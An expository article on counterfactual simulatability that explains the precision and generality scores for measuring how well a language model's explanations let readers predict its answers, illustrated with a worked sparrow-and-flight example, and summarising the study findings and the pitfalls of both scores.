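# Precision and generality: scoring how well an explanation lets people predict a language model

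## Predicting a model from its explanation

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, either by writing out their reasoning before they answer (a chain of thought) or by giving reasons afterwards when a user asks. These explanations are hard to judge because nobody has a record of the model's real reasons to compare them with. If an explanation describes how the model decides, though, someone who has read it should be able to predict how the same model will answer related questions. Researchers can therefore judge an explanation by how well it supports such predictions, a property they call counterfactual simulatability.

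In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) established the usual form of the test for free-text explanations, which has two scores. Precision is the share of the reader's predictions that are correct. Generality measures the variety of questions for which the explanation lets the reader make any prediction.

### How the test works

In their opening example, a user asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers yes and explains that Casablanca is in Morocco, that most Moroccans are Muslim and rarely eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would infer that pork is hard to find in Morocco and expect GPT-4 to answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered no.

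The full procedure goes like this:

1. The model under test receives a question and produces an answer and an explanation.
2. Someone, usually a second language model, writes further questions on which the explanation seems to bear. These are the counterfactuals. The word only means a related input that differs from the one explained.
3. A simulator, either a person or another model, reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and predicts what the model under test will answer to each counterfactual.
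4. The model under test answers the counterfactuals, and the experimenter compares its answers with the predictions.

In step 3 the simulator may also decline to predict. For example, an explanation about pork doesn't help predict whether GPT-4 will say it is easy to find a café in Casablanca. Chen and colleagues call such a question unsimulatable and leave it out of both scores. The remaining questions are the simulatable counterfactuals.

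People disagree about when an explanation is enough to predict a model's answer to a new question. Suppose a model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human is that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer about turtles and sharks, since it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others pointed out that it gives no lifespan for either animal. To reduce the disagreement, Chen and colleagues told annotators to treat the task as logical entailment and judge whether the question, answer and explanation together imply an answer to the new question. For example, if the new question is whether pigs can use chopsticks, the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies a yes, because the reader knows that pigs are omnivores, but "Omnivores can eat meat" doesn't imply any answer.

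The reader fills gaps with ordinary human knowledge, even where the model's assumptions may differ. This is a compromise, because probing those assumptions for every counterfactual would take too long. A model that wrongly classed pigs as herbivores, for example, could answer no about pigs and chopsticks consistently with its explanation, and the test would still count the reader's prediction as wrong.

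The simulator has to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one, which is easy to forget when the questions have right answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns the simulator in its instructions that the other model makes mistakes, so predicting the correct answer every time will not work.

### Predictive, true, plausible and faithful

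An explanation that passes this test is predictive, which is different from being true. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model correctly answers yes, because "all aquatic animals swim". The reader now expects the model to answer yes for starfish too. If it answers that starfish do not swim, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

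Now suppose the model does answer yes for starfish and every other aquatic animal. The explanation is still factually wrong, but it predicts the model's answers perfectly. In the BLT case, the explanation was factually correct but the prediction failed. A predictive explanation also doesn't have to describe sensible behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the description is accurate, a person monitoring the model learns exactly where it will refuse too much or too little.

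Plausibility and faithfulness are older terms, distinct from how well an explanation lets people predict a model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness for how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation persuasive, and assumes it is the model's actual reasoning.

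*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example of an explanation that may predict a model's answers without describing how the model produces them. It traces how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This is a correct and plausible account of addition, but it does not describe what the network did. A reader who believed it would still expect correct answers to other small sums, and would be right as long as Claude adds correctly.

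An explanation can also be faithful without helping people predict the model. A model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, as Chen and colleagues note, but no human can use them to predict what it will do.

Researchers disagree on how much successful prediction reveals about an explanation's faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. One explanation that failed this test shows the idea's appeal. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that when the numbers are equal, it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, so the stated principle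 was at best part of the reason for its first choice.

A correct prediction is weaker evidence than a failed one, because a reader can predict well for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg made a related point with an invented system that explains a model's output by highlighting words in the text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model only when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model works. Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings.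 According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can still assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

The more modest position is to treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour only, not internals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does this explicitly. In one of its cases, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should remove the error. With the names "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. This confirms that the names matter but leaves open how the network processes them.

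### The earlier human experiments

The idea of testing explanations by prediction is older than chatbots. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tasks for human subjects. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, as first described there, the person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and works out how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

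Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned these proposals into a controlled experiment. They changed the second task so that participants predicted the model's output on an input the experimenters had already edited, which is the sense of "counterfactual" that stuck. The models were small classifiers by today's standards: one labelled movie review excerpts as positive or negative, and the other used census-style records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations came from algorithms:

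- LIME fits a simple linear model around one input and lists the words or features that carry the most weight.
- Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model's output very probably stays the same.
- The Prototype method points to a similar known case.
- The Decision Boundary method shows a series of edits that flips the output.
- The Composite method combines the other four.

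The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations attached and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version once without and once with an explanation of the original output. In both tests, the change in accuracy between rounds estimates the effect of the explanations.

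Hase and Bansal also prevented some shortcuts. They used equal numbers of cases where the classifier was right and where it was wrong, so that guessing the true label would match the classifier's output only half the time. In the counterfactual test, half the edits left the classifier's output unchanged.

Participants gave 1,103 responses in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test. Without explanations, they predicted the model's output correctly 69.7% and 63.1% of the time, respectively. Only two effects of explanations were distinguishable from chance. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 points across the two tests, and the Prototype method raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. But the margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

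Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. These ratings did not predict who would get the counterfactual right. For the movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The ratings may still be useful, but this result is a good reason to run the prediction test instead of asking people whether they like an explanation.

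Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, repeated the before-and-after design with a language model's explanations of its own behavior. Their 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and were told to guess what "the robot" would answer, not what was true. Once they could read GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The study is small and the accuracy gain may be noise, but it is worrying that people became much more confident when their predictions were hardly more accurate.

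### From one score to two

Hase and Bansal had participants predict the classifier's output on every input, even when the explanation had no bearing on it, so that a method could not do well by producing very narrow explanations. This meant that participants sometimes had to guess. In one of the failures they report, the classifier had rated a review positive, and Anchor's whole explanation was the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the classifier's output changed to negative. Anchor's rule implied nothing about the new review because it depended on a word that was no longer there.

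A single accuracy figure mixes this kind of failure with the BLT kind, where the explanation clearly implies the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues separated the two by letting simulators decline to predict and measuring precision only on the cases where they did predict. Precision alone would again allow narrow explanations, which forced answers had ruled out, so they also measured generality, the diversity of the predictable cases. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" bears on more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork".

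They also applied the test to free-form prose, with counterfactuals written to suit each explanation, and found that precision did not correlate with plausibility. They left out the round of predictions made without seeing an explanation, which Hong and Roth, and Mayne and colleagues, have since restored.

### A running example

Both scores are simple enough to work out by hand on a small invented case. A user asks a model "Can sparrows fly?" and the model answers yes. The experimenter then puts ten counterfactuals to it:

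| Counterfactual | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Are sparrows able to fly? | Yes |
| Is a sparrow capable of flight? | Yes |
| Can eagles fly? | Yes |
| Can gulls fly? | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | No |
| Can ostriches fly? | No |
| Can kiwis fly? | No |
| Can bats fly? | Yes |
| Can bees fly? | Yes |
| Can dogs fly? | No |

The first two only reword the original question. The model happens to be right every time, so no odd belief about animals can interfere with a prediction.

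Suppose the model could have explained its answer about sparrows in any of four ways:

- **A:** "Sparrows can fly."
- **B:** "Birds fly unless their kind is flightless."
- **C:** "All birds can fly."
- **D:** "I weigh the relevant facts about the animal."

The simulator follows the entailment rule and uses ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that penguins, ostriches and kiwis are flightless birds, which matters for B. It does not read more into a statement than is there, so "all birds can fly" leaves open whether anything else can. C is close to an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, and the reader then expects a yes for penguins. D may be true, but it would fit a yes or a no about any animal equally well.

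## Precision: how often the predictions are right

Precision is the share of the simulator's predictions that match the model's actual answers. For tasks where the simulator infers a single answer, Chen and colleagues define it by a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

precision = (1 / |S|) × Σ 1{h(x′) = M(x′)}, summed over every x′ in S

- x′ is a counterfactual.
- M(x′) is the answer that the model under test gives to it.
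- h(x′) is the answer that the simulator infers after reading the original question, answer and explanation. If the simulator cannot infer one, h(x′) takes a special value meaning "no prediction".
- S is the set of simulatable counterfactuals, and |S| is their number.
- 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum counts the correct predictions.

Sometimes a reader can narrow down the possible answers without being able to pick one. Limpijankit and colleagues extended the definition to such cases by letting h(x′) be a set of answers. A prediction is then correct if the model's answer is anywhere in the set:

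precision = E[1{M(x′) ∈ h(x′)}], with x′ drawn from p

Here E means the average, ∈ means "is a member of", and p is the distribution of simulatable counterfactuals. In practice, experimenters average over the counterfactuals they have generated.

Suppose a travel assistant always recommends a bus, train, taxi, bicycle or car, and explains one recommendation with "I suggest public transport for trips within a city". For another trip within a city, the reader predicts the set {bus, train}, and the prediction is correct if the model recommends either one. The single-answer formula is the special case in which every set has one member. A set containing all five options amounts to no prediction.

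Limpijankit and colleagues call a counterfactual simulatable if the set of predicted answers is much smaller than the full range of possible answers, but they give no numerical cut-off. The cut-off matters because the model's answer is more likely to fall within a large set, so a vague explanation can score well on precision.

### Computing the score

1. Generate counterfactuals. Chen and colleagues had language models write ten for each explanation on StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. They used six per explanation on a second task, where the model picks the more helpful of two replies to an online post. The prompt asked for follow-up questions whose answers one could confidently guess.
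2. Decide which are simulatable. Despite that prompt, only about 59% of the StrategyQA counterfactuals qualified, and about 79% on the second task.
3. Record the simulator's inference. The simulator has to accept the model's claims even when they are wrong. In one of the examples in the instructions, the model has said that an elephant weighs about one pound, so the simulator should expect it to deny that an elephant can defeat a tiger. Human annotators could look up any facts that the explanation lacked.
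4. Put the counterfactuals to the model and compare its answers with the predictions.
5. Average within each explanation, then across explanations.

In the last step, averaging the precision of each explanation can give a different result from pooling all the predictions. Suppose one explanation leads to a single prediction, which is correct, and another leads to nine, of which five are correct. Their precisions are 1.00 and 0.56, which average to 0.78. Pooling all ten predictions would give 0.60, because the second explanation would have nine times the weight of the first.

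In the sparrow example, explanation C was "All birds can fly." It settles seven of the ten counterfactuals: the two rewordings and the questions about eagles, gulls, penguins, ostriches and kiwis. The reader expects a yes to all seven. The model answers yes to four of them and no for the three flightless birds, so the precision is 4/7, or 0.57. The other explanations work the same way:

| Explanation | Predictions | Correct | Precision | Correct out of all ten |
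|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Sparrows can fly." | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| B: "Birds fly unless their kind is flightless." | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| C: "All birds can fly." | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| D: "I weigh the relevant facts about the animal." | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 |

### Different explanations, different questions

A has a higher precision than C, but both readers are right on the two rewordings, the only questions that both explanations settle. C loses points on penguins, ostriches and kiwis, where A's reader makes no prediction. The two precision scores cover different questions, so comparing them directly can be misleading.

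In a real experiment, the difference would probably be greater, because the generator writes new counterfactuals for each explanation. It might write ten questions about sparrows for A and ten about assorted birds for C. Precision is still useful to a reader who wants to know how far to trust the predictions an explanation suggests. But ranking explanations by precision can be misleading unless one also looks at the questions used to compute each score.

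The generator also affects the score. If it had written only about common garden birds, C would have scored 1.00. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect language models to miss many of the possible simulatable counterfactuals, and they want the people who use or build a model to decide which distribution of questions they care about.

Hong and Roth's human study gives an idea of how large the effect can be, although its participants had to predict every answer. The study used several kinds of counterfactuals for the same set of GPT-4 explanations. One kind changed the strength of a word, for example from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", and participants who had read the explanations predicted 84% of GPT-4's answers correctly. Another kind was set in a changed world. For example, a question about whether the king of France visited Berlin became one about whether the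 president did, supposing that France had a president and no king. Participants predicted only 40% of the answers to these questions correctly.

### When the explanation settles nothing

Explanation D leads to no predictions, so its precision is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The experimenter must either leave such explanations out or assign them a score.

In their largest evaluation, Limpijankit and colleagues generated 50 explanations per task for each model and method. Their reported averages cover 43 to 48 of the 50 for news summaries, but only 24 to 36 for medical suggestions. They don't explain the gap, but the most likely reason is that the missing explanations had no simulatable counterfactuals.

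When many explanations lead to no predictions, the choice of how to score them can change the result substantially. In one medical test condition, the 24 explanations that received a score had an average precision of 0.48. Counting the other 26 as 0 would lower the average to 0.23, and counting them as 1 would raise it to 0.75. Neither number is well founded, because an explanation that leads to no predictions has been neither right nor wrong. It seems best to leave these explanations out and report how many there were.

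The table counts a question only if the explanation itself settles it. Under the entailment rule of Chen and colleagues, the simulator may also use the model's original answer. That answer was that sparrows can fly, which is enough to settle the two rewordings. Under this rule, D has two correct predictions and perfect precision, although the explanation contributed nothing to either prediction.

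### Quantities that resemble precision

Precision doesn't measure factual correctness, as the dolphin example showed. If the model wrongly answered yes for penguins, ostriches and kiwis, C's precision would rise to 1.00, while the precision of B, which is true, would fall to 0.57.

Precision is separate from how well the model does its task. Chen and colleagues found that their models answered 75.9% of the StrategyQA questions correctly and picked the better reply 66.7% of the time on the second task, yet precision was lower on StrategyQA (79.8%) than on the second task (89.0%). They suggest that precision depends more on how complicated the model's decision process is than on how often the model is right.

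A third quantity is accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Mayne and colleagues choose their counterfactuals without looking at the explanation. Most of their questions describe a person or patient from an existing dataset, and the counterfactuals are other records that differ in at most two features. The predictor must answer every question, once without the explanation and once with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and Karvonen and colleagues also use the same questions both times. The explanation therefore doesn't affect which questions are scored, and the two accuracies are directly comparable.

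Hong and Roth let their language-model judges decline to predict, and they report three numbers. The guess rate is the share of questions on which the judge makes a prediction. Selective accuracy, which corresponds to precision, is the share of those predictions that are correct. Overall accuracy counts every refusal as a mistake, so it equals the guess rate times selective accuracy.

In one of their conditions, GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written:

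| | Guess rate | Selective accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 56.6% | 84.3% | 47.6% |
| With explanation | 91.4% | 88.2% | 80.7% |

Selective accuracy rose by only four points, but overall accuracy rose by 33. The explanations helped mainly by letting the judge make many more predictions, which were about as reliable as the earlier ones, so precision alone doesn't measure most of the benefit.

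The word "precision" also has an established meaning in classification, where it is the share of items labelled positive that are positive. A spam filter's precision is the share of the messages it flags that are spam. This score ignores messages the filter doesn't flag, just as simulation precision ignores cases where the reader makes no prediction. But simulation precision has no positive class, so a correctly predicted no counts as much as a correctly predicted yes. B's reader predicts four yeses and three noes. Simulation precision uses all seven predictions, while classification precision for "yes" would use only the four yeses. "Selective accuracy" is arguably a clearer name for simulation precision.

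### Predictions that need the model's beliefs

A prediction can fail even when the model reasons exactly as its explanation describes, as with the model that wrongly classed pigs as herbivores. Chen and colleagues give another example in their prompt for generating counterfactuals. The original question is whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. The model answers no, because the hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The suggested follow-up is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The simulator predicts yes, because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

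The explanation gives the pea's weight and the method of comparing weights, but not the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. If that estimate is a tenth of a gram, the model will apply the same method and answer no, and the prediction will count as wrong. Mayne and colleagues object that a question like this mainly tests whether the model's information about the world matches the simulator's.

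The objection is a good one, because precision doesn't show which of the two kinds of failure occurred. Suppose a reader predicts the wrong answer on one question in five. Expected precision is 0.8 whether the model follows its stated method but holds a different belief from the reader's on those questions, or shares the reader's beliefs but departs from its stated method.

A missing belief matters more when the comparison is close. The annotators' instructions include a case about Olympus Mons, a mountain on Mars. The model's explanation is that the mountain is about 22 kilometres tall and would therefore stick out of the Mariana Trench, which is about 11 kilometres deep. The follow-up question is whether it would also stick out of the Japan Trench. The explanation doesn't include that trench's depth, which is about 8 kilometres, but the model could believe it was 20 and still answer yes.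 With the pea and the dollar bill, the prediction depends on two weights being equal, so even a small error could change the answer.

Whether this is a flaw also depends on the purpose of the test. People who rely on an explanation will fill its gaps with their own knowledge, so a wrong prediction about the dollar bill is a failure for them. Mayne and colleagues want to find out whether the model misdescribed its reasoning, and the wrong prediction is much weaker evidence of that. They reduce the problem by keeping the counterfactuals close to the original question, but this tests the explanation on a narrower range of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest letting people ask the model follow-up questions to learn what it believes before they predict.

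### How noisy the score is

Each explanation's precision is usually calculated from only a few predictions. If the true precision is q and the simulator makes n independent predictions, the score's standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is √(q(1 − q)/n). With a true precision of 0.8 and five predictions, that is √(0.16/5), or about 0.18.

An explanation with a true precision of 0.8, tested on five counterfactuals, gets a perfect score about 33% of the time and a score of 0.6 or lower about 26% of the time. A worse explanation, with a true precision of 0.6, will score at least as high in about 36% of comparisons if it is also tested on five counterfactuals. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 64 predictions for the first explanation alone.

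These numbers are realistic. Limpijankit and colleagues generated three counterfactuals per explanation for their human evaluation and five for their automatic one. Chen and colleagues generated ten per explanation on StrategyQA, of which about six were simulatable on average. With six predictions, the standard error is about 0.16.

The formula also assumes that the predictions fail independently, which is often untrue. C fails on penguins, ostriches and kiwis for the same reason, so a generator that often writes about penguins will produce several failures at once. If the generator had written only five of C's seven simulatable questions, the precision could have been anything from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on how many were about flightless birds. Precision is also noisier when annotators disagree about what an explanation implies, or when the model answers the same question differently from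 one run to the next.

Precision varies much less when averaged over many explanations. With 100 explanations and five independent predictions for each, the sampling error from the choice of counterfactuals falls to about 0.02. Precision is therefore better for comparing models or explanation methods than for judging a single explanation.

The noise also makes it harder to find out what precise explanations have in common. Chen and colleagues compared four explanations of each question and found no correlation between precision and plausibility. They argued that noise in the plausibility ratings could not explain the lack of correlation, since the raters agreed with one another far more than the ratings agreed with precision. But precision scores based on about six predictions are noisy too, which could hide a weak relationship, though it would be less likely to hide a strong one.

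### Long outputs

For a long output such as a news summary, nobody can list all the texts that an explanation leaves possible. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore split the explanation into atomic units, meaning separate pieces of information. If a model explains that its summary should include the key event, its date and a quotation, there are three units. A new article is simulatable only if it contains something corresponding to every unit. The precision for that article is the share of the units that also appear in the model's new summary:

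precision = |{a : a ∈ e and a ∈ M(x′)}| / |{a : a ∈ e}|

Here e is the explanation, a is one of its units, and the vertical bars again count the members of a set.

If the new summary mentions the event and the date but has no quotation, the score is 2/3. The set-valued formula would give 0, because the reader's set contains only summaries with all three units. The atomic version gives partial credit, so its scores can be higher than the set-valued formula's but never lower. It also has no penalty for extra material, so a summary that repeated the whole article would score 1.

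Medical advice needs one more step, because the units in the patient's question differ from those in the model's answer. For example, an explanation may mention persistent sneezing and recommend an allergy test. Limpijankit and colleagues sort the units into patient details and suggestions. They use the details to determine whether a new question is simulatable and the suggestions to determine the precision.

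## Generality: how varied the predictable cases are

Chen and colleagues added generality to expose explanations like A in the sparrow example, which has perfect precision but settles only rewordings of the original question. It measures how much the simulatable counterfactuals differ from one another:

generality = 1 − (1 / (|S|(|S| − 1))) × Σ α(x′, x″), summed over all ordered pairs of different x′ and x″ in S

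- S is again the set of simulatable counterfactuals and |S| is their number, so |S|(|S| − 1) is the number of ordered pairs.
- α(x′, x″) is the similarity of two counterfactuals, usually between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical).

Generality is one minus the average similarity between two simulatable counterfactuals. The average leaves out pairs of a counterfactual with itself, which always have a similarity of 1. These would make up half of all pairs in a set of two but only a tenth in a set of ten, so including them would give smaller sets lower scores just because of their size.

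The formula for generality doesn't use the model's answers. In the sparrow example, readers of B ("Birds fly unless their kind is flightless") and C ("All birds can fly") can predict answers to the same seven questions, so B and C have the same generality, even though C's reader gets three of them wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose an explanation settles whether eagles, gulls and penguins can fly. We use invented similarities of 0.9 for eagles and gulls, 0.4 for eagles and penguins, and 0.5 for gulls and penguins. The average is 0.6, so the generality is 0.4.

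Now the generator also writes "Are eagles able to fly?", which the similarity measure scores as identical to the first question. That adds three pairs, with similarities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4. The average over all six pairs is 0.68, so generality falls to about 0.32, even though the explanation now lets people predict the model's answer to one more question.

A duplicate perhaps deserves no credit, but a question about a new species can lower the score too. If the fourth question is instead about herons and has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the other three, generality falls to 0.35. Generality measures how spread out the questions are rather than how many there are, so an extra question raises it only if it is less similar to the existing questions, on average, than they are to one another.

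This can produce odd rankings. An explanation that settles two questions with a similarity of 0.1 has a generality of 0.9. One that settles a hundred questions with an average similarity of 0.5 has a generality of only 0.5, although most people would find it far more useful.

If only one counterfactual is simulatable, there are no pairs, so generality is undefined (the formula divides zero by zero), although precision can still be calculated. This probably happens in practice. In one of the medical conditions tested by Limpijankit and colleagues, 24 explanations had 55 simulatable counterfactuals between them, or about 2.3 each, so some may well have had only one. It seems better to leave such explanations out, as with undefined precision, because giving them a generality of 0 would treat a lack of data as evidence of narrowness.

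### Other ways to measure variety

The problem with averages is well known in research on diversity. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) examine the average distance between pairs of items, which equals generality if distance is one minus similarity. In their example, 16 points spaced evenly in a square with sides of length 1 have an average distance of 0.71. The highest possible average, 0.91, comes from putting four points at each corner and leaving the rest of the square empty.

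An equivalent set for explanations would contain five rewordings of each of two unrelated questions. If rewordings have a similarity of 1 and unrelated questions a similarity of 0, this set has a generality of 0.56. Ten different questions with an average similarity of 0.5 would score lower, at 0.5. A generator is unlikely to produce the first set by accident, but *Challenges of Generating Structurally Diverse Graphs* (2024) warns that optimising the average distance can lead to degenerate solutions.

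Some other measures do take the number of items into account. The Vendi score is roughly the effective number of distinct items in a set:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, after dividing every entry by the number of items. The resulting score is 1.99 for the two questions with a similarity of 0.1, about 19 for a hundred questions that all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, and exactly 2 for the two unrelated questions with five rewordings each. These results are much more sensible than the ones generality gives.

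The Vendi score also has a flaw, because it can fall when items move apart. Mironov and Prokhorenkova found three points on a circle where moving one further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. None of the existing measures they examined had all three properties they wanted: the score should rise whenever items move apart, replacing a duplicate with any new item should raise it, and small changes in distance should change it only slightly.

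*How Much Space Has Been Explored?* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler count for collections of molecules, called #Circles, which is the size of the largest group of items that are all further apart than some threshold. The count depends heavily on the threshold. If a hundred questions are all 0.5 apart, a threshold of 0.4 gives a count of 100 and a threshold of 0.6 gives a count of 1. A computer can check all 1,024 subsets of ten counterfactuals, but the computation becomes infeasible for large sets, which is why Mironov and Prokhorenkova call the measure impractical.

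### What counts as similar

All of this assumes a sensible measure of similarity between two questions. Chen and colleagues used three, and they disagree badly.

**Jaccard similarity** compares questions as sets of words. It removes common function words such as "can" and "to", then divides the number of words the questions share by the number of distinct words across both. "Can eagles fly?" and "Can gulls fly?" share one of the three remaining words, so their similarity is 1/3.

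This measure doesn't detect paraphrases. Explanation A ("Sparrows can fly") settles only the two rewordings, "Are sparrows able to fly?" and "Is a sparrow capable of flight?". After removing the function words, these have no words in common, because "sparrows" and "sparrow" count as different words. Their similarity is 0, so A has a generality of 1.00, the highest possible score. Explanation C ("All birds can fly") settles seven questions, but its generality is only 0.78 because most of them contain the word "fly". The measure therefore ranks A as more general than C. Treating singular and plural as the same word changes the scores to 0.80 for A and 0.77 for C, which leaves the order the same.

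**BLEU** was designed for judging machine translations. It measures how many of the short word sequences in one text, usually one to four words long, also occur in the other. Unlike Jaccard similarity, it takes account of word order, but it too gives low scores to paraphrases that use different words. It also works poorly for short questions, because the standard score is zero unless the texts share at least one four-word sequence.

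**Cosine similarity** uses a language model, called an encoder, to turn each question into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A good encoder should give the two sparrow questions very similar vectors, so A's generality would correctly be close to 0.

Evidence from other tasks favours the third approach. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of sentences about a couple walking a dog in a park. One set contains near-identical paraphrases, and the other has more varied content, including a sentence in which the couple leave the dog behind. The paraphrases scored higher on a diversity measure based on BLEU (0.593 against 0.486), while the varied set correctly scored higher on a Vendi score based on sentence vectors (2.689 against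 1.916). Nonsense sentences also scored high on diversity measures based on word overlap. The reference ratings in the wider study came from GPT-4o, which agreed with human judges about 81% of the time.

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested diversity scores that, like generality, are computed from the average similarity of pairs. They asked crowd workers to write sets of replies with either varied or uniform content, using different words in both cases. For example, one uniform set contained five ways of saying "not much" in reply to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" Measures based on word sequences were poor at distinguishing the two kinds of set. Neural measures were better, but people were much better than any automatic measure. People also did better rating the diversity of a whole set than rating the similarity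 of each pair, which suggests that averaging over pairs loses information even when people judge the similarity.

Cosine similarity also has a weakness, because questions can be close in meaning and still test different things. An encoder will probably place "Do all birds fly?" and "Do some birds fly?" close together, since they differ by one word, but Explanation B implies a no to the first and a yes to the second. An explanation that lets people predict both answers is more informative than one that lets them predict the answers to two paraphrases, but its score may be barely higher.

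### The influence of the generator

Like precision, generality depends on which questions the generator happens to write. Chen and colleagues compared several generators on StrategyQA. Their scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Generator | BLEU | Cosine | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Both, mixed | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Polyjuice | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

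Polyjuice is an older system that edits the original question without looking at the explanation. About 56% of its questions were simulatable, the same as for GPT-4, but they were much less varied. Mixing the questions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 raised the generality score by about 12% on average compared with using either model alone, although the explanations had not become any more general.

A generality score means little unless the reader knows which similarity measure was used. In the table, the same mixed set of questions scores 0.30 with cosine similarity and 0.73 with BLEU.

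The wording of the generator's prompt probably matters too. Chen and colleagues asked for one follow-up question at a time, and their prompt didn't ask for variety. Its examples mostly stay close to the original question. A question about the Palace of Westminster leads to one about the White House, and a question about the US Air Force leads to one about the US Army. A model that imitates these examples will write questions similar to the original even when the explanation also applies to less similar ones.

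Generality scores are hard to compare between tasks because they depend partly on how the test cases are generated. In the automatic evaluation by Limpijankit and colleagues, explanations of news summaries had a generality of 0.59 to 0.67, and explanations of medical suggestions only 0.19 to 0.21. Part of the gap comes from the explanations themselves, since a rule about mentioning the key event applies to nearly any article, while a list of symptoms applies to few patients. Some also comes from the prompts, because the generator was told to write news articles with diverse content but medical questions containing the symptoms in the explanation.

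Comparing explanations within one task is safer because they share the same generator and prompt. Even then, the generator's own tendencies may make the cases more varied for some explanations than for others.

Limpijankit and colleagues also checked whether the number of counterfactuals affects generality, and they report no noticeable differences. Their figures are less reassuring:

| Counterfactuals generated per explanation | 3 | 5 | 10 |
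|---|---|---|---|
| Generality, news summaries | 0.497 | 0.512 | 0.595 |
| Generality, medical suggestions | 0.187 | 0.218 | 0.227 |

Generating more questions raises the generality score in both tasks, by 0.10 and 0.04. Both increases are larger than the differences in generality between the three models in the main evaluation. If the questions were independent draws from a fixed distribution, generating more of them would make the score less noisy but wouldn't change it on average. The increases could be chance, since the check used only ten explanations for news and 30 for medicine. Or a generator told to write many diverse articles at once may produce more varied ones as the list gets longer. Either way, it would be unwise to compare generality scores from experiments that used different numbers of counterfactuals.

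### Coverage in Anchors

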